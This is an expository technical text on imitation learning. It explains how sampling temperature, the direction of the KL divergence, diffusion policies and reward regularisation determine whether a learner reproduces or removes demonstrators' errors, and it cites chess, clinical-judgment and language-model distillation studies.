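A learner that outputs probabilities can take common actions more often than it learned them. Sampling at temperature *T* means raising each learned probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to one. At temperature 1, this leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches zero, the most probable action becomes certain. Mode-seeking training can have a similar effect. For a choice between two exits, the learner's chance of taking the right one changes as follows:

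| Temperature | Demonstrators right 70% of the time | Demonstrators right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 16% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

The effect is easiest to see in a single choice. *B-score* (2025) repeatedly asked GPT-4o for a random digit, and the model favoured 7. At temperature zero, it always gave its most likely answer. Raising the temperature to 1.5 weakened the preference, but the model still answered 7 roughly 40% of the time.

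Behaviour that depends on many small choices may change much less. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave stories a female protagonist 78.6% of the time at temperature 1 and 81.7% of the time at temperature zero, where it always took the most probable next word. The protagonist's gender depends on the prompt and the preceding words, not on a single choice, so always taking the most probable word does not raise 79% to 100%. Developers have to measure each behaviour at temperature zero, because a majority tendency will not always become a certainty.

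Small shifts can build up when one learner's output becomes training data for the next. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) followed this process for 13 rounds. The share of toxic text stayed at 14.5% with ordinary sampling but fell to 11.5% with beam search, which looks for the most likely text. Favouring common text helped here because the unwanted behaviour was also the less common one. Beam search also made the models much more repetitive.

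### When a learner can beat its best demonstrator

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ask when a learner can outperform its best demonstrator, which they call transcendence. They start with an ideal learner that has unlimited data and can represent any policy. Each demonstrator supplies an equal share of the recordings in every situation.

This learner's probabilities are the average of the demonstrators' probabilities. If three demonstrators choose the right action 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, the learner chooses it 70% of the time. A policy's expected reward is the average of the rewards for each action, weighted by how often it takes that action, so the learner's expected reward is also the average of the demonstrators'. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so plain imitation cannot beat the best demonstrator, even if all errors are independent (Proposition 1).

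The gripper's learner beat all its operators without any change in temperature. This is consistent with the proof because the learner outputs the mean action, which already leaves out most of the scatter. A learner that sampled from the operators' full distribution of actions would reproduce their slips.

Lowering the temperature changes the learner's probabilities, so they are no longer an average of the demonstrators'. Zhang and colleagues prove that if always taking the most probable action beats the best demonstrator, then sampling at any sufficiently low temperature does too (Proposition 2). Their formula for temperature differs slightly from the usual one, but both give the same result as the temperature approaches zero.

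They then give two cases in which the most probable action is the best one. In the first, a single demonstrator sometimes acts completely at random and otherwise perfectly (Proposition 3). Suppose a chess player has 20 legal moves and plays at random 90% of the time. The best move then appears 14.5% of the time (10% on purpose and 4.5% by luck) and every other move 4.5% of the time, so a learner at temperature zero plays perfectly.

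In the second case, each demonstrator is perfect in some situations and random in the rest (Proposition 4). If ten players each master a different tenth of all positions, their pooled recordings look the same as those of the single player above. In every position, one specialist always plays the best move and the other nine choose at random, so the best move appears 14.5% of the time and the others 4.5% each.

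Both proofs depend on mistakes not favouring any particular wrong move. Suppose the nine non-specialists all play the same wrong move 16% of the time instead of 5%, and spread their other choices evenly. That move then makes up 14.4% of the recordings, and the best move makes up 14.0%. The learner at temperature zero therefore always plays the wrong move, even though a specialist in the data always played the best one.

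Low-temperature sampling favours the action that appears most often in the demonstrators' pooled recordings. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among demonstrators, but it can give a different result from a vote in which each demonstrator backs their most frequent action. Suppose one demonstrator goes left 55% of the time, another goes right 55% of the time, and both otherwise take the correct middle path. The middle would get no votes, but it makes up 45% of the pooled recordings, against 27.5% for each side, so the learner chooses it.

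### Chess models trained on weak players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained chess models called ChessFormers, each with 50 million parameters, on human games from the website Lichess. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those rated up to 1300, and a third from those rated up to 1500. The models learned to predict the text of a game one character at a time, without seeing the board or being told the rules. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish.

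At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500. This is a large gain for the first model, because under the standard rating formula a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% of the available points. Neither model exceeded its demonstrators at temperature 1. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed its demonstrators at any temperature.

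These ratings are harder to interpret because a model forfeited the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. Lowering the temperature might therefore have raised a rating by preventing illegal moves rather than by improving the legal ones. It could also have lowered a rating by causing more forfeits, since five attempts at almost zero temperature are practically the same attempt.

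An analysis of individual moves suggests that the play itself improved. For each move in 100 games by the 1000 model, Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 alternative moves at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance from 37.8% to 39.95%, and the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%.

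The gain was uneven, and a few positions improved by relatively large amounts, some by more than five percentage points. This fits how weak players often lose, by playing reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment. If different players blunder in different ways, the most common move avoids most of the blunders. The average gain was 2.15 points, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the total came from those few positions.

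Zhang and colleagues also ran two smaller tests. In a simulation with five experts whose errors were independent, the learner beat the best expert when the experts differed enough and the temperature was low. In the second test, lower temperatures improved language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions. It did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training data, so it is evidence that low temperatures help, but not that learners can surpass their demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors and say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

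### Why the 1500 model did not improve

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because its data were less diverse. They think a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but that more than extra mistakes separates a 1500 player from a 2000 player. Low-temperature sampling can remove random mistakes, but it cannot add knowledge that nearly all the players lack.

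They tested this by measuring the entropy of the players' moves, which is high when players spread their choices over many moves and low when most choose the same one. As they predicted, entropy was highest in the data from players rated up to 1000 and lowest in the data from players rated up to 1500. However, they could measure it only in positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which are mainly openings and endgames. Most positions after move 16 appeared only once, so the test misses much of the middle game.

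Entropy is also a poor measure of whether voting will work, because it doesn't distinguish good moves from bad ones. Four invented positions illustrate the problem:

| Players' choices | Entropy | Commonest move |
|---|---|---|
| Best move 40%, six bad moves 10% each | 2.5 bits | Best |
| Best move 22%, one bad move 28%, five others 10% each | 2.7 bits | Bad |
| Best move 90%, five bad moves 2% each | 0.7 bits | Best |
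| Best move 40%, one bad move 60% | 1.0 bits | Bad |

Low entropy in the 1500 data could mean that the players made few mistakes, leaving little for a vote to remove, or that they made the same mistakes. High entropy in openings could reflect a choice among several good moves. With only three data sets, anything else that changes steadily with rating would fit the results equally well.

The network may also have reached its limit. The two models that improved both ended up rated roughly 1500. If that is about the best a network of this size can do with this training, a model whose demonstrators include players rated 1500 has no room to surpass them.

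*Chessformer* (2026), which describes an unrelated system with almost the same name, gives some support to both explanations. Weak players' moves were so inconsistent that prediction accuracy levelled off at around 50%, which suggests plenty of random error to remove. Earlier systems struggled to imitate strong players and often had to search through possible moves, which suggests that imitation becomes harder as demonstrators improve.

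Two further experiments would help separate the explanations. One would use a chess engine to check how often the most common move in the 1500 data is also the best. The other would train a larger network on the same games. If the larger network passed 1500, lack of diversity could not be the whole explanation. Shared error would be the more likely cause if the network did not pass 1500 and the most common moves were often wrong.

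### Demonstrators who mostly act where they are competent

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested voting in a setting where they controlled every error. They invented many facts about fictional people and places and simulated experts who each knew only some of them. For every fact an expert did not know, the researchers substituted a false version, for example by replacing one country with another. They then trained the language model GPT-2 on ten million paragraphs by these experts.

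With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. The right answer can still win a vote among experts who are usually wrong if their wrong answers are scattered. For example, if 50 countries could complete a sentence, the right one would get about 20 of the 100 votes, and each wrong one would get fewer than two on average.

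Abreu and colleagues drew each expert's errors independently, so the result shows how voting works but not how often real demonstrators meet its conditions. If 25 of the 100 experts had shared the same false belief, that belief would have received more votes than the truth. The researchers acknowledge that people without expertise often share misconceptions, and for such cases they describe a second route, called skill selection.

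Skill selection works when demonstrators act more often in the situations they understand. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. Across both fields, each is right 70% of the time. If each writes 80% of the recorded answers in their own field, a learner that samples at temperature 1 is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the time. It beats both without a lower temperature. Proposition 1 does not apply because the two do not supply equal shares of the recordings in every situation.

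Abreu and colleagues prove that a learner can beat both of two demonstrators in this way only if, on average, the better demonstrator in a situation also supplies more of the recordings of it. This condition is not sufficient, because it could hold even if the lawyer were better in both fields, as long as she wrote mostly in the one where her advantage was larger. The learner would then still be worse than her, because it would mix in the cryptographer's answers.

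In the experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 topics and used a parameter α to vary how strongly experts kept to the topics they knew. An expert writes down a fact with probability α × (accuracy on its topic) + (1 − α). At α = 1, experts never write about topics on which they are always wrong, and at α = 0.8, they write down a fifth of the facts in those topics. Even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts, the model became almost perfectly accurate with enough experts and a high enough α.

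The researchers still generated false facts separately for each expert, so the setup does not appear to include the shared misconceptions that motivated it. Shared misconceptions would make the task much harder. Suppose that 1% of experts know a topic perfectly and the other 99% all believe the same falsehoods about it. The truth outnumbers each falsehood only if 0.01 is greater than 0.99 × (1 − α), which requires α to be above about 0.99. If 10% know the topic, α has to be above about 0.89. Skill selection can therefore overcome a shared error only if nearly everyone who holds it stays quiet.

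A developer can also model each demonstrator separately. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes a chess model with several networks, each trained on one grandmaster's games, and a component that chooses among them for each position. It scored up to three points higher against a weak setting of Stockfish than a single network made by averaging the specialists' parameters. It also beat versions whose specialists were trained on randomly mixed games, so the benefit did not come just from having several networks. The result suggests that pooling demonstrators can lose useful differences between them, although averaging parameters isn't the same as averaging moves.

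### Replacing clinicians with models of themselves

Psychologists removed random error from expert judgments in this way decades before modern imitation learning. In judgmental bootstrapping, a researcher fits a formula to predict an expert's judgments, then uses the formula in place of the expert. The researcher doesn't use the correct answers to fit the formula, so the method is a form of behavioural cloning.

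In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) analysed the ratings that 29 clinical psychologists had given 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from neurotic to psychotic. The clinicians saw only each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula, a weighted sum of the scores, to that clinician's ratings. He then compared the ratings and the formula's predictions with the patients' actual diagnoses.

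The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the clinicians and 0.31 for their formulas, and 86% of the formulas beat the clinician they imitated. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% still beat their clinicians, so the advantage did not come only from testing the formulas on the patients they were fitted to. The advantage varied from place to place, and clinicians beat their formulas on average in two of the seven groups of patients.

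The formulas won because they were consistent. Goldberg used an equation that splits a clinician's accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = (*G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ) + non-linear part

*G* measures how closely the clinician's weighting of the scores matches the best weighting, *R*ₑ how well the best weighting predicts the diagnoses, and *R*ₛ how well a weighted sum predicts the clinician's own ratings. The linear part is the product of these three, and the non-linear part is the valid insight that a weighted sum misses. For the average clinician, the linear part is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or about 0.24, and the non-linear part is about 0.05. Their sum roughly matches the measured 0.28. The formula is perfectly consistent, so it has no *R*ₛ term, and its accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Compared with the clinician, it gains about 0.07 from consistency and loses about 0.05 of valid insight.

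Later research found similar but uneven gains. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from medical diagnosis to weather forecasting. Replacing people with formulas raised the correlation with the correct answers by 0.07 on average (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the interval for experts included zero. This is only weak evidence that novices benefit more, since the two groups mostly did different tasks. After correcting for measurement error in a subset of the data, Kaufmann and Wittmann estimated an overall gain of 0.23, and experts then benefited more than novices.

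They also report that formulas did better on 42 of the 52 tasks, but their list of results, rounded to two decimal places, has 35 gains, six zeros and 11 losses. A developer can expect a modest improvement on average, but a consistent copy will not necessarily beat its demonstrator on a given task.

In Goldberg's data, averaging several clinicians' ratings helped more than making one clinician's ratings consistent. The average rating of all 29 clinicians correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses. A formula fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed much of the random error.

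But averaging did little to improve how the clinicians weighted the questionnaire scores. *G* rose only from 0.68 for a typical clinician to 0.72 for the whole group. With the best weights, the group's formula would have reached 0.46 instead of 0.33. The 0.46 is slightly optimistic because Goldberg fitted those weights to the same patients, but a simple published formula still reached 0.44. Most of the remaining gap must come from weighting errors that the clinicians shared. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 warning that if judges have "common misconceptions" about the information, a model of their judgments will reproduce them.

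The most accurate clinician, with a correlation of 0.39, beat the average of all 29. Goldberg could identify this clinician only by checking the judgments against the diagnoses, because neither consistency nor agreement with the group reliably indicated who was best. Clinicians who agreed closely with the group had formulas about as accurate as the group's average, while those who disagreed had formulas that were much better or much worse.

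## Choosing a training objective

Two learners trained on the same recordings can have different faults if their training objectives differ. Suppose a fifth of the demonstrators share a distinct bad habit. One common objective can produce a learner that acts somewhere between the good behaviour and the bad, while another can produce one that ignores the bad behaviour. If most demonstrators share the habit, the second objective can make the learner adopt it completely.

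### What each direction penalises

Both objectives are KL divergences. Let *p*(*a*) be the share of demonstrators who take action *a* in a given situation, and *q*(*a*) the learner's probability of taking it. The two directions are:

forward KL = Σ *p*(*a*) log(*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*))

reverse KL = Σ *q*(*a*) log(*q*(*a*)/*p*(*a*))

The sums run over all possible actions, and the logarithms are natural. Forward KL weights each log ratio by the demonstrators' probabilities, so it is infinite if the learner never takes an action that some demonstrators take. An action that only the learner takes adds nothing to the sum and increases the divergence only indirectly, by taking probability away from the demonstrators' actions. Reverse KL uses the learner's probabilities as weights, so it is infinite if the learner takes an action that no demonstrator takes.

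Suppose 70% of drivers at a junction take exit A, 29% take exit B and 1% run onto the verge. The two directions rank two simple learners in opposite orders:

| Learner | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes exit A | infinite | 0.36 |
| Chooses all three equally often | 0.44 | 0.97 |

By forward KL, the better imitator is the one that runs onto the verge a third of the time.

The formula shows why behavioural cloning minimises forward KL. Splitting the logarithm gives Σ *p*(*a*) log *p*(*a*) − Σ *p*(*a*) log *q*(*a*). The first sum depends only on the demonstrators, so training cannot change it. The second term, including its minus sign, is the average negative log probability that the learner gives to the demonstrators' actions, which is the logarithmic loss used in cloning. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the same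 identity for a student model that learns from a teacher's word probabilities. Squared error is the special case in which the learner outputs a bell curve of fixed spread σ centred on *m*. The negative log probability of an action is then (*a* − *m*)²/2σ² plus a constant, so minimising squared error also minimises the logarithmic loss.

Forward KL is also easier to compute than reverse KL. It requires only a sample of the demonstrators' actions and the learner's probabilities for them. Reverse KL requires the demonstrators' probabilities for the learner's actions, which recordings do not contain.

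### Two groups of demonstrators and one bell curve

Suppose 80% of demonstrators choose good actions near 0 and 20% choose bad actions near 1. Within each group, actions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The learner outputs a single bell curve of the same width, so training can only move its centre.

Forward KL is lowest when the centre is at the demonstrators' mean action, 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Few demonstrators act there, since about 98% act below 0.2 or above 0.8. An action of 0.2 may be harmless if the number is a grip force, but it may be the worst choice available if 0 and 1 are two ways round a tree.

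When the learner's distribution is centred at 0, nearly all its actions fall among those of the good group, where the demonstrators' density is 0.8 times the learner's. The reverse KL is therefore log(1/0.8), or 0.22. When the distribution is centred at 1, the demonstrators' density is only 0.2 times the learner's, and the reverse KL is log(1/0.2), or 1.61.

| Centre of the learner's bell curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
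|---|---|---|
| 0 (good) | 9.5 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 (the mean) | 7.5 | 2.2 |
| 1 (bad) | 39.5 | 1.61 |

The bad action is a local minimum of reverse KL, because a small move away from 1 in either direction raises the divergence. Between the two groups, the divergence peaks at about 9.4, near 0.52. Training that lowers it by moving the centre in small steps therefore ends at 0 if it starts below the peak and at 1 if it starts above. To avoid the bad action, a developer can start from a clone, which sits at 0.2, on the majority's side of the peak, or train from several starting points and keep the run with the lowest divergence.

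Neither precaution helps if 80% of demonstrators act badly instead of 20%. Forward KL then puts the centre at 0.8. Reverse KL has its lowest value, 0.22, at the bad action, 1, and the good action becomes a local minimum with a value of 1.61. A run that starts from a clone now begins on the bad side of the peak, and the run with the lowest reverse KL always acts badly.

The learner doesn't always imitate the larger group, because a narrow learner also fits consistent behaviour better than scattered behaviour. Suppose 60% of demonstrators act well but with a spread of 0.5, and 40% act badly with a spread of 0.1. For a learner with a spread fixed at 0.1, reverse KL is about 1.6 at the good action and 0.9 at the bad one, so minimizing it favours the bad action. Systematic errors are consistent almost by definition, so the learner can imitate a minority that shares one even when each member of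 the majority acts roughly correctly.

Reverse KL helps little when the two groups act similarly. If the bad group acts near 0.2 instead of near 1, the two bell curves overlap heavily, and the optimum is 0.04 under forward KL and about 0.03 under reverse KL. Reverse KL can discard a separate wrong way of acting, but it does little to correct a slight bias in some demonstrators.

Letting the learner adjust the width of its bell curve doesn't fix the problem with forward KL. In the original example, the best fit is still centred on 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.41, and 43% of the learner's actions fall between 0.2 and 0.8, where only about 2% of demonstrators act.

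### When the direction stops mattering

The two divergences have different optima in this example only because the learner cannot match the demonstrators' distribution, a condition that descriptions of "mode-covering" and "mode-seeking" often leave out. Both divergences are zero when the learner's distribution equals the demonstrators' and positive otherwise. A learner that could output two bell curves in any proportion would therefore have the same optimum under both, where it would copy the demonstrators' 80/20 split and act badly 20% of the time. *SelecTKD* (2025) derives the same result for language models, where the student's optimum in either direction is the teacher's distribution.

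*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the condition with two learners. The first could output only a single bell curve, which settled on one peak under reverse KL and spread over all the peaks under forward KL. The second had a separate probability for every value and recovered all the peaks under both objectives.

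The choice of direction therefore matters when the learner is too limited to match the demonstrators or when training stops early. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that both conditions are normal for language models, because small students cannot match a large teacher's probabilities over a huge vocabulary and training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

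The effect of stopping early follows from how fast each objective changes the learner. A language model computes a score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, give the slope of each divergence with respect to the score of option *v*:

forward: *q*(*v*) − *p*(*v*)

reverse: *q*(*v*) × (log(*q*(*v*)/*p*(*v*)) − reverse KL)

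Suppose there are two options, and demonstrators choose the first 40% of the time while the learner chooses it 0.1% of the time. The slope of the forward KL is −0.399. The slope of the reverse KL is about −0.0065, roughly 60 times smaller, because it is multiplied by the learner's small probability of choosing that option. A learner trained with reverse KL is therefore slow to pick up behaviour it rarely produces. This protects a competent learner from a demonstrator's bad habits, but it also keeps an unskilled learner from acquiring good ones.

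Changing the direction of the KL divergence does not reliably remove a misconception that appears in 20% of a large language model's training text. A model with enough capacity will learn to reproduce the misconception at that rate with either direction. Lowering the rate requires something beyond imitation at temperature 1, such as low-temperature sampling, weighting the demonstrations by quality, or using a reward.

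### Diffusion policies

This problem was most obvious in earlier robot learners, many of which output a single action or a single bell curve. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026), a deterministic clone predicted paths averaged between valid routes and failed every attempt on four synthetic tasks. Diffusion policies were meant to solve this. They turn random noise into a sequence of actions over many small steps, so different noise can lead to different actions, and in principle they can represent any number of modes.

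In practice, diffusion policies may not keep all the ways of doing a task that appear in the demonstrations. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained ten policies, differing only in their random seeds, to push a T-shaped block through half a turn, which works equally well clockwise or anticlockwise. They paired every demonstration with its mirror image in each training batch, so the data favoured neither direction. On average, a policy made 97.6% of its attempts in its preferred direction, and eight of the ten never used the other direction in 50 attempts. The preferred direction varied with the seed.

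The problem came from what the networks had learned. When the researchers replaced the network with a formula computed directly from the demonstrations, the same sampling procedure produced both directions about equally. From the same 256 noise samples, the formula's outputs matched 174 different demonstrated action sequences, while the networks' outputs matched 2.6 on average. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the random pairing of noise with actions during training. Once noise has blurred the two directions together, the network's best prediction is close to their average. If the network does not learn to separate them as the noise decreases, small chance effects in training push all its outputs toward one direction.

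Both ways of acting in these demonstrations were good, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one is an error. But if demonstrators were evenly split between a good and a bad way of acting, the same kind of collapse could give a developer a safe policy from one training run and a bad one from the next. Testing a single seed would not reveal this. The researchers' remedy, which matches each action to nearby noise, increased the share of the rarer mode by a factor of 6 to 14.6 on three tasks. That increase is desirable only if the rarer mode is a valid alternative rather than a mistake.

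Sparse data cause a different failure. Robot recordings almost never contain exactly the same history of observations twice, so each history comes with a single action. Chew Chia (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, cites earlier findings that diffusion policies trained on such data memorise that action. A policy that does this cannot average out the demonstrator's slips, so it copies them along with the intended actions. Chew Chia proposes querying the demonstrator several times from exactly the same observation. More queries brought the policy closer to the demonstrator's full distribution of actions, but repeated queries are much easier for a program to answer than for a person.

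### Estimating reverse KL with a discriminator

Researchers who wanted a mode-seeking learner first had to estimate reverse KL from recordings. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, brought this problem and several existing methods under one formula:

divergence = Σ *q*(*x*) × *f*(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*))

Here *x* is either a situation and an action or a whole recorded sequence. The function *f* determines the divergence: *f*(*u*) = *u* log *u* gives forward KL, and *f*(*u*) = −log *u* gives reverse KL.

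Ke and colleagues show that behavioural cloning minimises forward KL over whole sequences as well as single actions. The probability of a sequence is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for the learner and the demonstrator, so they cancel in the ratio of the two sequence probabilities, leaving only the action probabilities. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a learner to fool a classifier, minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that stays finite even when one policy never does what the other does.

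They link DAgger, which collects the expert's actions in situations the learner has reached, to total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. This link is looser because DAgger minimises an upper bound on total variation. DAgger changes which situations the learner trains on, but it still compares actions within each situation using the logarithmic loss, and so forward KL.

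To estimate reverse KL, a developer can train a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that an action came from a demonstrator rather than the learner. Suppose demonstrators take an action 10% of the time and the learner takes it 40% of the time. With equal numbers of examples from each, a perfect discriminator gives the action a 20% chance of having come from a demonstrator. The odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which equals *p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*). The developer can therefore use the discriminator's log odds to estimate the log ratio without knowing either probability, as *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* explains (Arenz and Neumann, 2020). Averaging the negative log odds over the learner's actions gives an estimate of reverse KL.

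Training then alternates between two steps. In the first, the learner acts and the discriminator trains on the results. In the second, reinforcement learning (trial-and-error learning from a score) makes the learner's actions look more like a demonstrator's.

The estimate is weakest where demonstrators rarely act, which is also where it matters most. Ke and colleagues point out that the quantity their own version has to learn grows without limit there, so an accurate estimate may need exponentially many samples. Their method also gives a lower bound on the divergence, so a low estimate doesn't guarantee a good match.

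Their clearest results come from problems small enough to compute exactly. In one, the demonstrator chooses actions *a* and *b* half the time each and never chooses *c*. The learner has three possible policies: always *a*, always *b*, or a mixture that chooses *a* and *b* with a small probability each and otherwise *c*. The learner chose always *a* when minimizing reverse KL, and the mixture when minimizing forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the mixture chooses *c* 90% of the time, its forward KL is log(0.5/0.05), or 2.3, while that of always choosing *a* is infinite. The mixture's reverse KL is infinite, while that of always choosing *a* is log 2, or 0.69.

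In a second problem, a grid of nine squares, the demonstrator passes an undesirable central square on either side. Minimizing reverse KL again produced a policy that takes one of the two routes, while minimizing the other divergences produced a policy that interpolates between them.

The larger experiments provide less evidence about demonstrator error. On six simulated control tasks, the reverse-KL method earned more reward than the Jensen–Shannon method on three and about the same on the other three. But the demonstrations came from a trained program with only one way of acting, so there was no second mode to avoid. Both methods also got stuck until the researchers added the true task reward with a weight of 0.2, and an imitation learner would not normally have access to that reward.

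Hudson, Durugkar and colleagues (2022), in *ABC*, came closer to testing bad demonstrations. Their method trains a discriminator on fixed recordings and then adjusts the policy to produce whatever the discriminator rates most demonstrator-like. In a simulated hopping task, they took 200 recordings from a good program and added 100 from a program acting at random:

| Recordings | Behavioural cloning | ABC |
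|---|---|---|
| Good program only | 631 | 622 |
| Good and random programs | 10 | 527 |

These random errors ruined the clone because errors cancel in an average only if they are centred on the best action. Random actions that are spread evenly across the permitted range have an average in the middle of that range, whatever the best action is. If the best action is 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1 and a third of the recordings in that situation are random, the mean falls to 0.6. The most common action is still 0.9, which is why the errors did not ruin the mode-seeking method.

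Hudson and colleagues found an even larger gap when the demonstrations contained two good modes, which were trips to two different targets. Cloning scored 0.22 and ABC scored 758, although cloning scored over 750 on either target alone. The random program was an easy test, though, because its errors never concentrated on one wrong action. Hudson and colleagues also leave open how their objective relates to reverse KL.

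### Adding a reward

A reward lets training separate good behaviour from bad without relying on which is commoner. Developers of language models routinely combine the two signals. In the standard procedure that Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a model first imitates expert answers. Reinforcement learning then raises its reward while a KL penalty keeps it close to the imitation-trained model, which serves as the reference. The usual objective is:

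average reward − β × KL(learner, reference)

The number β is the regularisation strength, and the usual penalty averages the log ratio over the learner's own actions. Zeng and colleagues and GX-Chen and colleagues both give the policy that maximises this objective:

new share of an action ∝ reference share × exp(reward/β)

In the earlier example of 80/20 demonstrators, suppose the good behaviour has a reward of 1, the bad behaviour has a reward of 0, and β = 0.5. The good behaviour's weight rises from 0.8 to 0.8 × exp(2) = 0.8 × 7.39 = 5.91, and the bad behaviour's stays at 0.2. After rescaling, the bad behaviour's share is 0.2/6.11, or about 3%. If 80% of the demonstrators act badly instead, its share is 0.8/2.28, or about 35%.

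| Regularisation strength | 20% bad at first | 80% bad at first | 99% bad at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 71% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 35% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.4% |

So a reward can make good behaviour more common than bad even when bad behaviour starts as the majority, which choosing between forward and reverse KL does not reliably do. The two behaviours become equally common when β equals the reward gap divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their reference shares. For an 80% bad majority and a gap of 1, that is 1/log 4, or 0.72, and good behaviour is more common at any lower β. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this rule in a simulation with two peaks, where the rarer peak had the higher reward. They predicted that the learner's preference would switch at a β of about 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

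Their main point is that which modes survive depends much more on the reward gap and the penalty strength than on the direction of the KL penalty. A forward penalty gives a different formula for the optimum, but the learner can still keep several modes or only one. At the low strengths in common use, it usually keeps one. With β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the odds of the better-scored answer over the other more than 10⁴³ times what they were under the reference policy. At that setting, a trivial scoring error has the same effect as a real difference in quality.

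Changing β doesn't alter the relative probabilities of two behaviours with the same reward. So if the reward doesn't distinguish a shared error from the right behaviour, the error stays as common, relative to the right behaviour, as imitation made it. The reward also only multiplies the reference's probabilities, so it can't produce good behaviour if no demonstrator ever acts well and the reference gives good behaviour a probability of exactly zero. A trained language model rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero, but a very unlikely behaviour may never be sampled during training, and then no reward can reinforce it.

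GX-Chen and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards so that every answer above a quality threshold becomes equally likely, however rare it was in the reference. This preserves good minority behaviour, but it would also make a rare error as likely as the good answers if the reward wrongly scored it above the threshold.

### Language models that learn from their own outputs

When the demonstrator is another language model, a developer can read its probabilities directly and needs no discriminator. This makes reverse KL practical, and it is the usual choice in on-policy distillation. In this method, the student writes an answer, the teacher gives its probabilities for each next word, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The conventional alternative uses forward KL on text the teacher writes.

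The two methods are hard to compare because they differ both in the direction of KL and in whether the student or the teacher writes the training answers. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested all four combinations on mathematics problems, using a small student (0.6 billion parameters). Reverse KL raised average accuracy by 2.45 percentage points. The gain was 3.68 points when training covered only the first 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of each answer and 1.21 points when it covered 4,096.

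Piskorz and colleagues also separated the two choices, but reached a different ranking. Averaged over medical, scientific and arithmetic tasks, their students scored 71–73% with forward KL in every configuration and from 35% to 72% with reverse KL. The results depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The two rates they compared were 20 and 100 times the one Zhao and colleagues used, so reverse KL may need smaller steps. The two studies also used different models, tasks and training lengths, and nobody has yet run an experiment that would show why their rankings differ.

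The student's capacity probably matters as well. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that the gains from reverse KL were most consistent for students with fewer than two billion parameters, which fits the idea that the direction of the KL divergence matters most when capacity is limited. But the students that did badly with reverse KL in the Piskorz experiments were just as small, so size alone cannot explain the results.

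In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a student trained with forward KL reached a logarithmic loss of 2.42 on held-out text, against 2.70 with reverse KL. Forward KL seems better here partly because it is designed to reduce this loss. The loss measures how well each student predicts text, so the comparison gives little evidence of which one acts better.

#### New facts and unwanted habits

Forward KL has its clearest advantage when teaching the student things it doesn't know. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this by having a model learn recent news from a version of itself. The model answered 38% of questions correctly with forward KL and 11% with reverse KL. The gap was smaller on tool use, where the model already had some ability, with 66% for forward KL and 56% for reverse KL. Both results fit the slope formulas, because reverse KL barely changes the probability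 of an option when the student gives it almost none. Reverse KL should therefore also be slower to pass on a teacher's false beliefs, though these experiments did not test that.

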